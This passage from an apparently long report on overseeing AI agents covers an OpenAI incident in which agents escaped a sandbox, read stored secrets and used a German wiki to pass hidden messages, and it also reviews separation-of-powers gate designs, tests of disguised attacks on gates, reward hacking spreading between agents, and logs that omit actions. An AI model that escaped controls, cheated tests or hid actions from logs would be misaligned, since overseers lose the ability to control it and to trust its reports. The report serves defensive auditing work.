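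Work may continue for hours even after a decision to stop. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the stored secrets and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also fell on a weekend. Nothing published shows that weekend staffing slowed the response, but the timing of these alerts is a good reason to hold stop drills on Sundays.

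A halt also requires a complete list of what is running. Staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 OpenAI identified another version still in use. A stop drill should therefore compare the jobs responders stopped with the scheduler's records to check that none were missed.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI reduced the safeguards on purpose because the evaluation was supposed to measure what the models could do, and a filter that blocks attack code would have hidden that. This is a good reason to remove filters, but it doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor that silently alerts a human barely affects the model's ability to attack software.

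OpenAI also argues that the production safeguards on its customers' models would have flagged the behaviour. In later experiments, the production instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls them preliminary. They are reasonable evidence that customers faced much less risk than the intrusion might suggest, but the internal tests were no safer, because they ran without the safeguards.

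According to OpenAI, its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors catch this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. The earlier alert would also have helped only if it had led to a better response than the one on June 27.

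The signals are clearer in hindsight. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, so a responder in June had no precedent to compare it with. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. The summary's wording fits the record better. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also conclude that OpenAI missed multiple chances, beginning in late May.

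Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words such as "rogue" can also mislead investigators. They want inquiries to examine the design of the test environment and management's decisions as well as the models' behaviour. The events of June 27 support their view, since the security tool worked and humans chose to let the run continue.

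### The corrective plan

The main security principle in OpenAI's plan is that controls should be independent of one another. Each security objective should have several overlapping protections, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. The company also promised to centralise its incident response, which had been divided among security, safety and research teams. OpenAI's documents of August 26 mix completed changes with planned ones. For example, the technical report has entries that begin "OpenAI is developing" under the label "Changes made".

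| Control | In force by August 26, according to OpenAI | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | High-risk code must run in stronger sandboxes, with separate network controls at two levels | Continuous automated attacks on the company's own defences |
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors must cover tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | More sensors on individual machines, and tripwires for intruders |
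| Escalation | The most severe alerts page staff at any hour | Definitions of severity, and a list of teams that must respond |
| Authority to stop | Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Company-wide shutdown tools, and automatic shutdown if nobody answers |

The 30-minute rule is an improvement because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. The June responders would have had no reason to let the run continue, since they had confirmed that the alert was real. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, and in August the company was still defining which alerts count as severe.

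OpenAI's time limits look adequate for an attack like the one on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, and staff then have 30 minutes to judge it. If the same limits had applied to that day's security alert, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before OpenAI's first record of agents reading the secrets. This assumes staff answer promptly and the pause takes effect immediately. Neither August document reports a drill that tested these assumptions.

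There is some evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop work even when this delays its plans. It ended all training and use of the research model on July 25, and a month later its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, was still on hold. Almost all the evidence that the new controls are operating comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings about the incident and identify improvements, but OpenAI does not say that CrowdStrike tested the finished repairs. METR and Redwood reviewed roughly the week of the breach, so they could not cover later repairs.

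An auditor could test the promised independence by switching off one control at a time in a copy of the research environment. For instance, if disabling the sandbox's network control also stops the alerts, the two are not independent. The auditor should also look for any administrator account, password store or software supplier that both depend on, because one stolen credential can disable two separate products if it controls both.

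### Similar incidents

A company may stop a problem internally without telling outsiders about it. OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months, making more than 15,000 edits, according to independent researchers cited by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the alarm led to a halt, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish its own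 framework.

The European Union requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin once a model is on the market. The research model behind most of that breach was never put on the market. A rule with this limit can miss incidents in internal testing, where safeguards may be weakest.

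Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real-world systems during tests before release. An auditor at any of the three companies should ask for every case in which a model under test reached a system it had no permission to use, and compare when the first signal appeared with when the work stopped.

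## Separation of powers inside an AI system

During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI depended on alarms and the people who answered them. An alternative is to build the AI system so that an agent can't take an important action until another component allows it. Designs with a *separation of powers* give rule-making, execution and review to different components, none of which can do another's job. Researchers published several such designs in 2026. In most of them, a language model proposes an action and something else decides whether it happens. The hard part is showing that the agent can't bypass that decision, and computer security has had criteria for this since 1972.

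### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it worried about a legitimate user who would write a program to take over the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the *reference monitor*. It checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

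1. It is always invoked.
2. It is tamper-proof.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly, so it was not tamper-proof.

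The same requirements apply to an AI agent that pays invoices, where the monitor is a program that checks each payment before the bank receives it. To test the first requirement, an auditor uses the agent's credentials to try to send a payment straight to the bank. If the payment goes through, the agent can skip the monitor. For the second, the auditor uses the agent's account to try to edit the monitor's rules and settings or read its signing key. For the third, the auditor asks how much code the monitor contains, including everything it relies on, and who has analysed it.

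Anderson had little faith in attack tests alone. Testers can find flaws, but if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. The third requirement is therefore complete analysis. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) cites seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers have proved correct, as evidence that real software can meet this requirement. A large language model can't, because nobody knows how to analyse its behaviour completely. The paper argues that a defence must be outside the model to prevent the agent from bypassing or altering it. An instruction in the agent's prompt fails because its effect depends on the model following it.

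Even a perfect monitor only enforces the list of permitted actions that people give it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that the concept of a monitor doesn't determine which approvals or evidence an action should require. If the list lets an invoice agent pay any supplier any amount, the monitor will allow a ruinous payment.

### Four designs and what their authors tested

*Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) proposes Policy–Execution–Authorization (PEA), an architecture for agents that use tools such as email and payment systems. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) starts by criticizing existing software for letting each agent plan, carry out and evaluate its own work, which Ruan calls a "logic monopoly". *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) develops that idea for agents that belong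 to different owners and trade with one another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) covers agents that work on a company's internal records.

| Design | Who makes the rules | Who acts | Who reviews | What enforces the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEA | People in the organisation, who maintain a table of permissions and a set of hard rules | A language model proposes, and a separate program executes | An authorisation program before each action, and a filter on the model's written output | Signed permissions that each work once |
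| Ruan's earlier design | A legislation branch, which sets limits for each task | Agents in isolated computing environments | An adjudication branch, before any result goes out | Programs on a blockchain, and secure hardware |
| AgentCity | Agents vote on rules for tasks, within a constitution that people write | Software that agents supply | Automatic checks, then a panel of people | Programs on a public blockchain |
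| Five-plane | The company, through its policies and the permissions it delegates | The company's agents | One decision engine before and during the work, and auditors afterwards | The company's existing network, identity, device and data controls |

#### Policy–Execution–Authorization

In PEA, a language model turns a user's request into a structured one, such as a transfer of up to $500. The authorisation layer looks up which capabilities that type of request needs and rejects the request if it includes any others. A separate model then compares the structured request with the user's original words, to catch an agent that has started pursuing a goal of its own. Hard rules forbid certain actions, including any attempt by the agent to edit its own permissions. If every check passes, the layer signs a token that works once and expires within five minutes, and the execution layer acts only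 on a valid token.

Xiang attacked a prototype with 10,000 hostile inputs, and no action ran without a valid token. By the sampling formula for audits, a clean run of 10,000 would put the failure rate below about 0.03% for inputs of the same kind, but an attacker can try other kinds. The prototype also acted in a mock environment. In a real company, an agent might get around the gate with a forgotten password for the payment system, which a mock environment doesn't have. Xiang's proof that agents can't bypass the gate assumes that "no bypass path exists", and Xiang describes the 10,000 trials as turning this assumption into a tested fact. That description is too strong, because Anderson's warning about failed attacks applies here.

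Some attacks succeeded without any bypass. In a second test of 5,000 tasks, 3.9% of attacks got a harmful request approved, compared with 41.2% when the prototype didn't check for drift. Most successful attacks described a different goal in words close to the user's. Xiang acknowledges that the guarantee about goals assumes the model won't do this. That assumption is questionable because the design otherwise treats the model as hostile. The test also required a similarity score of at least 0.82, while the design's default is 0.40, so the results don't describe a system with the default setting.

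PEA does reasonably well on size, because its table has at most 100 combinations of capabilities, few enough for people to read and check. One authorisation step uses another language model, which nobody can verify. The other checks still have to pass, so a mistaken or compromised model there could block useful work but couldn't grant the agent anything new.

#### AgentCity and its predecessor

In AgentCity, agents propose, debate and vote on rules for dividing up work. An approved rule becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. Anyone can read the contract, which is useful because people can't read the agents' reasoning. Other software then carries out the work under the contract, and a panel of at least five people can freeze agents or penalise the humans who own them.

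Ruan and Zhang write that an automatic check makes unconstitutional rules "impossible" by rejecting any contract that violates the constitution. The check covers only four matters, such as whether the budget is within bounds and whether the contract respects the separation of branches, and a harmful rule could satisfy all four. The design also assumes that all economically significant actions go through the blockchain, and it doesn't guarantee that the services doing the work are correct internally. It further assumes that the four "clerk" agents, which run debates, check proposals and turn votes into contracts, can be trusted. This version includes no analysis of what happens if a clerk misbehaves.

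Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with 200 agents over 200 rounds to compare no governance, rules in prompts, enforced contracts and the full design. They had not yet chosen the main language model. One of the design's eight trust assumptions is that human judges will act competently and in good faith. The experiment replaces those judges with a program that follows fixed decision rules, so even a good result would provide little evidence for that assumption. They left a full test against attackers to a later paper.

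The earlier paper supports its design with a case study of an international financial settlement, worked through at the design level. Such a case study can reveal missing steps, but it can't show that the branches would restrain one another in practice. Both papers come from the NetX Foundation, and the earlier one gives NetX's own token a central role, so the foundation has a stake in people adopting the idea.

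#### The five-plane architecture

Tallam's design concentrates judgment in one component, the reasoning plane. The other four planes, which are the network, identity, device and data controls that companies already have, carry out its decisions. Tallam's reason for centralizing judgment is that each separate control has information about only part of what an agent is doing. One control may allow the agent to read a confidential document and another may allow it to email an outsider, although nobody would allow the two together. The reasoning plane has access to the agent's whole plan and its history. When one agent acts for another, the reasoning plane also limits the acting agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds.

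Tallam built the core of the decision engine and measured it. The limit on delegated permissions held in every trial, and decisions took a few millionths of a second. Tallam argues, but does not show by experiment, that the engine covers every step and stops seven kinds of threat, and leaves a test with live agents to future work. The threat model also places the reasoning plane inside the trusted boundary, so Tallam assumes that Anderson's second requirement is met. If the engine makes a mistake, all four other planes will carry it out, whereas four separate controls might have disagreed.

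Goujon (2026), an IBM engineer, proposes another separation of powers in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* and is unusually candid about such gaps. The book labels its main claims as guaranteed by construction, argued, targeted or measured, and no figure in it is labelled "measured". Even the guarantee that every permitted action carries a verified authorisation holds only if every path to an action passes through a correct checkpoint.

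These designs therefore assume much of what Anderson wanted builders to demonstrate. This is partly unavoidable, because whether another path exists depends on the particular installation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* lists the absence of other paths as a deployment assumption. An auditor can't infer that absence from the paper, or from another company's installation of the same software.

### An experiment with four roles

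*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from tests of a working system on a Windows computer. In that system, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule. Each approval applies to the exact contents of the file that will run and can be used once.

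Jing wrote and finalized 313 test cases before evaluating any version of the system. They consisted of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a disguised forbidden action past the gate, 31 attempts to misuse an approval or change something after it was granted, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised attacks could not have run on the computer, so the main results include only the other 117.

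Jing ran the cases on eight variants of the system, adding protections step by step. These five show the progression:

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that reads commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Four roles, with a check of the file just before it runs | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
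| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

In cases where something changed after approval or someone misused an approval, the file check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to disguised attacks, which it was not designed to stop.

The sandbox, which limits what any program can change on the computer, stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got through everything else. As Jing emphasises, it alone accounts for the fall in the attack success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, and it works independently of roles such as planner and auditor. The gate and the other roles had already stopped 79 attacks, but no variant had the sandbox without the gate, so the experiment can't show how many of those 79 the sandbox would have stopped by itself.

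The 7.7% is also partly a calculation, because for the last row of the table Jing simulated what the sandbox would block. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, using a copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates match closely, but none of the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed did so. Three of the five real successes deleted files in the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox permits changes, and stray files contaminated the result of a fourth. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file outside the workspace without any warning.

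Jing also ran attacks with the real sandbox on and then off. In 45 of 88 pairs of runs, the sandbox stopped an action that went ahead without it, and the reverse never happened. This is better evidence for the sandbox than the matching percentages.

#### Telling the model to ask first

Instead of using these controls, a company could tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave that instruction to three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and had each judge 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

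The 78.1% figure should be interpreted with care. Jing's main figures count a request for approval as permission, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. This is a sensible worst-case assumption, and Jing applied it to the gate as well, but a model that asked first, as instructed, could still count as a failure. One of the three models never refused anything, so it was counted as permitting 100% of dangerous operations, yet it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers. With an attentive human to answer such requests, the models would have done better than the main figures suggest. The models were also tested on fewer cases than the gate, so the results show a large difference but don't measure it exactly.

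#### Four defects that nobody saw in the design

Testing revealed four defects in Jing's system that a design review had not revealed. One was a programming error that made the gate refuse some requests it should have considered, which looked like extra strictness in the totals. Another was that the gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could change the file after approval. In a test with decoy files, two of seven such changes led to a real deletion. A third let an agent reuse an approval, and the fourth lost log records when several programs wrote at the same time.

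The gate had only 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, which is tiny compared with GCOS III, yet it still had these faults. Small size makes complete analysis possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone does it. By Anderson's reasoning, the security mechanism also includes the sandbox and the parts of the operating system that enforce it, which are much larger than the gate.

In Jing's tests without a sandbox, two attacks reached the live system through a route that Jing had not closed and deleted a protected file. A check after each case detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file. Anyone who repeats such tests at an AI company should expect similar accidents.

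#### What the experiment assumes

Jing assumes that the agent is hostile or hijacked and can submit anything to the gate, but can't alter the gate, the policy file or the records. Jing therefore takes Anderson's second requirement as given. That assumption may not hold against the strongest models, since the agents in OpenAI's July incident read credentials belonging to the company's own security tool.

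The experiment also excludes cooperation between agents, attacks through software suppliers, and agents persuading humans to give them wider access. Of these exclusions, cooperation matters most for separation of powers. A person can't normally approve their own request, but an agent may be able to do so by passing it through another agent, according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. The percentages also may not carry over to another system, because the experiment used one author's test cases on one computer.

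### Checks that fail together

Two reviewers are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose a gate and a second check each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of dangerous actions (0.05 × 0.05) get past both.

Reliability engineers have long known that duplicate safety equipment tends to fail together, for example because the same crew serviced both pumps. A simple way to allow for this is the *beta-factor* formula. It takes a fraction β of each check's failures to have a cause that disables both checks, and treats the rest as independent. If each check fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is

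β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 5% and a fifth of failures sharing a cause, this gives 1% + 0.16% = 1.16%, more than four times the figure for independent checks. Most of that, the 1%, comes from the shared causes.

Making the two checks more independent would therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third. A third check with the same failure rate and the same shared causes would lower the chance that every check fails only from 1.16% to about 1.01%, because the shared causes would defeat it too. Keeping two checks but halving the fraction of failures with shared causes, from a fifth to a tenth, would lower it to about 0.70%.

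The one-fifth is only an illustration, and nobody has established a typical value for AI systems. An auditor can estimate the overlap between two checks by giving both the same 1,000 dangerous actions. If each check misses 50, they would share two or three misses if their failures were independent, and about 12 if β were one-fifth. This estimate still understates the risk from an attacker, who will look for an action that defeats both checks and then use it every time.

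One common reason agents in separate roles aren't independent is that they run on the same model. If the planner wrongly judges a request to be harmless, a reviewer running the same model may make the same mistake. AgentCity has some agents repeat high-value tasks so that others can compare the results, but Ruan and Zhang concede that if one compromised model were behind all of them, their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. They recommend using models from several providers. That should help, although those models learn from much of the same text and may still make some of the same mistakes.

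An administrator shared by several components can undo the separation between them without changing any model. In Jing's setup, the agent could not reach the gate, the policy file or the records, but all three were on one computer, so an intruder with full control of it could have changed them all. An auditor should make separate lists of everyone who can change the gate, the executor and the records, and look for names on more than one list.

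Shared inputs are harder to avoid, because a reviewer has to see what it is reviewing. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that a monitor which is itself a model reads the text of the action it judges, so hostile text can influence both the monitor and the agent. A conventional program that reads only a payment's account number and amount is much harder to manipulate with such text, but it can still be wrong if it and the agent rely on the same false record, such as a forged invoice.

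### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up the same failure from one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In most of the experiments, the agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

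Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Testing agents one at a time would therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how often a team cheats.

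In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The agents apparently took a description of how the check worked as permission to cheat.

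One of the experiments added an AI reviewer, the standard remedy in a separation of powers. It read the submitted code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. Rejected submissions stayed visible, so their code still showed other agents a way past the test.

The same reviewer had a different task from the workers and kept rejecting cheats, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the study, that a whole system of agents becomes corrupt together. Vaid did not test how reviewers would act if they could see that other reviewers had approved cheats, which would be the more worrying case for a system in which agents vote.

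Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents given only those agents' written notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

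Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may not be stable, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The study is also narrow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, which is very different from deciding whether to approve a dangerous action.

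The findings still suggest some simple precautions. If three agents check the same result, they should commit to their answers before they can see each other's. A system can also keep rejected work out of the shared record and start a fresh agent for each task. PEA already has a similar rule, under which the planning model cannot read the audit log and receives only status codes after an action. Xiang intended this to keep the model from learning where the gate's limits are, but it would also keep the model from seeing other agents' bad examples.

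### The price of judging from outside

A gate outside the model gives the same verdict on an action regardless of which model proposed it, and it works without anyone having to trust that model. Jing's comparison suggests the security benefit is large. The drawbacks include refused work, delay and extra machinery that can fail.

The 11.1% refusal rate in Jing's experiment is based on six refusals in 54 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The simulation had refused 11 tasks, but Jing found that five only read files and that the real sandbox would have allowed them. The other six refusals occurred because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted locations. The gate itself refused no ordinary task. Aligning the two lists might therefore prevent many of these refusals, although Jing did not test that.

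If the rate did stay at 11.1%, an agent that attempts 1,000 tasks a day would leave 111 for people to deal with. At five minutes each, that is more than nine hours of work, so staff will want to widen the permissions. Xiang's results suggest that this would let more attacks succeed. The success rate was 2.1% under a strict policy that allowed 12 combinations of capabilities and 7.4% under a looser one that allowed 31. No action bypassed the gate under either policy, so a company that monitored only bypasses would not notice that it had become less safe.

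*Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that must immediately release or refuse an action often lacks the information to decide, so it must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. It proposes holding the action's effects in a staging area while the agent continues, then checking them before releasing them. This works well for an agent that edits files, but much less well for one that needs a reply from the outside world, because a message gets no reply while it is held.

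According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decision than a check close to the resource. A check inside the payment system can reliably block a transfer above $500, but it may not have access to the conversation in which the user asked to pay a different supplier. A check beside the model can compare the payment with that conversation, but it is useless if the agent can reach the payment system by another route. The paper recommends using both, along with several layers in between.

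Layers slow a system down and make the whole harder to understand. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) includes an example in which answering one question takes 27 exchanges between components. It recommends putting components on separate systems only where they need different credentials or levels of trust, or must grow or change at different rates. PEA adds an estimated 100 to 185 milliseconds, most of it for the language model that checks the output. A person waiting for an email draft wouldn't notice that delay, but it would add up for an agent that takes thousands of small steps.

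These drawbacks look acceptable for actions that are easy to describe and hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and access to model weights. A small conventional program can decide whether to allow such actions, and a sandbox should back it up. A separate language model can help by looking for problems that fixed rules miss, provided it can refuse actions but not approve them.

The argument is weaker for decisions that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Even a gate that meets all three of Anderson's requirements can check only that the committee has approved the safeguards.

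## Logs, signatures and hardware attestation as evidence

An auditor usually has to reconstruct a policy gate's decisions from log entries months later. The entries need enough detail for this, and the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has altered or omitted any. Cryptography is good at exposing altered entries, but it can't by itself reveal that a decision was never logged.

### What a record has to contain

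Suppose an agent pays invoices through a gate that allows payments of up to $500. To show that the gate checked a particular payment, the log needs these details:

| Detail | Example | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Agent 7, for the accounts team | Checking that the agent had permission |
| Exact request | $400 to account 1182 | Detecting a change of amount or recipient |
| Rule version | Payment rule 3, with a hash of its text | Applying the rule in force at the time |
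| Decision | Allowed, with the facts the gate relied on | Repeating the decision |
| Execution | The bank's receipt for $400 to account 1182 | Comparing the payment with the request |
| Times | Request 09:00:01, decision 09:00:02, payment 09:00:04 | Confirming that the decision came first |

Standards for such records are still incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agents' identities requires seven fields in each audit record, including the requested action but not details such as its recipient. If an agent had approval to pay one supplier but paid another, an auditor couldn't tell from a log with only these fields. The gate should also record its refusals, as *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends, because a log that contains only approvals could come from a gate that allows everything.

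The source of each log entry also matters. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. Company policy requires the server's approval, so the email violated the policy. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own software recorded a click under the user's account.

### Hash chains

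In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, || means joining two pieces of data, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones in this example:

| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, $400 to account 1182, rule 3, allowed | H(h_0 \|\| r_1) = 5c1a |
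| 2 | 09:05, $9,000 to account 2047, rule 3, refused | H(5c1a \|\| r_2) = e07b |
| 3 | 09:10, $250 to account 3310, rule 3, allowed | H(e07b \|\| r_3) = 92d4 |

If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 2, its hash becomes, say, 3b66, which doesn't match the stored e07b. If they also replace e07b with 3b66, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches.

But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards. The new chain might end in f815 and would pass every internal check. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, since the first two entries still form a valid chain. A signature doesn't prevent either change if the person rewriting the log holds the signing key.

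An outsider who received the hash 92d4 at 09:10 can expose both the change to entry 2 and the loss of entry 3. An outsider whose latest hash is e07b can expose only the change. The company should send out hashes often, because anyone who controls the log can rewrite, undetected, whatever came after the last hash sent. The recipient could be the auditor or a public timestamping service. According to *Mandato* (2026), timestamps from providers that qualify under EU rules carry a legal presumption of integrity.

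### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects only the records that are written to it. In a September 2026 study of a four-role agent system, Jing tested the system's log. The log was complete when the system handled cases one at a time, but when two programs wrote to it at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without any error message. The loss rose to 21.93% with four writers and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were left incomplete. The software that read the log silently skipped malformed lines, so its users would not have learned of the damage.

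Nobody had tampered with the log, and a hash chain calculated over the surviving lines would have verified despite the missing records. Jing fixed the fault with a lock that lets only one program write at a time. With the lock, no records disappeared in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

An auditor can check whether a log loses entries by sending 1,000 numbered dummy requests from eight programs at once and counting the entries. At Jing's rate of loss, about 313 would be missing. If the gate numbers each request before trying to record it, a lost entry also leaves a gap in the sequence. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about agents, uses such numbers, but they can't be used to detect actions that take an unmonitored route.

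Software can also write a false log from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually keeps the log. They made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 false records. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted in 19 of 28 runs tool calls that the model had made.

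Zhao proves that signatures cannot reveal actions an agent left out of its log. For example, an agent's log could contain the same two approved emails in each of two months, even though in the second month the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out. The logs and their signatures are identical, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict on both months. If the auditor concludes that every email had approval, that is wrong for the second month. A single unapproved email is still enough to disprove the claim, provided the list of approvals is complete.

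The remedy is a second record that the agent's software doesn't write. For invoices, this could be the bank's list of payments. Comparing the two records is the same completeness test that an auditor would use on human approvals. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model and of the programs that the harness started. Using rules fixed in advance, they compared this ledger with the harness's own records and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On a different set of records, human readers without a ledger noticed only 37% of the alterations.

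These results come from short coding tasks, and the method assumes that the harness can't edit the ledger and that the ledger's operator is honest. Dai and colleagues partly checked the operator's honesty by obtaining the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the ledger exactly. Few companies could do the same today. None of the 16 agent frameworks the study examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. However, language models made that assessment, and people did not recheck it.

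### Governance receipts

A governance receipt is a signed record of one decision and the rules behind it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that issues a receipt each time an agent asks to do something important. AgentBound checks the permissions the owner has delegated, the owner's rules of conduct, and a description of what the action does on the destination site, then applies the strictest resulting verdict. In the paper's example, an agent asks to launch an advertising campaign. The delegated permissions allow it, but version 3 of the owner's rules calls for review, so the receipt records that a human must approve it.

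The process has four steps:

1. AgentBound assembles the request, the verdicts and references to the exact versions of the rules.
2. The agent signs the receipt.
3. AgentBound signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the final decision together, so a later change to any of them invalidates its signature.
4. An auditor checks both signatures, retrieves those versions of the rules, repeats the decision and compares the results.

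If an auditor repeats the decision and gets the same result, that is strong evidence that the decision followed from the rules and the recorded facts, but it doesn't show that those facts were true. For example, if a rule allows an action only when the agent is at least 90% confident, and the agent falsely reports 95%, the auditor will reach the same wrong decision as AgentBound.

Independent sources can supply some of the facts instead of the agent. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent needs signed statements from three sources before it can deploy software. Each statement names the intended action and has an expiry time, which prevents the agent from reusing an old one. The agent can't make up a statement by itself, although a source can still sign something false.

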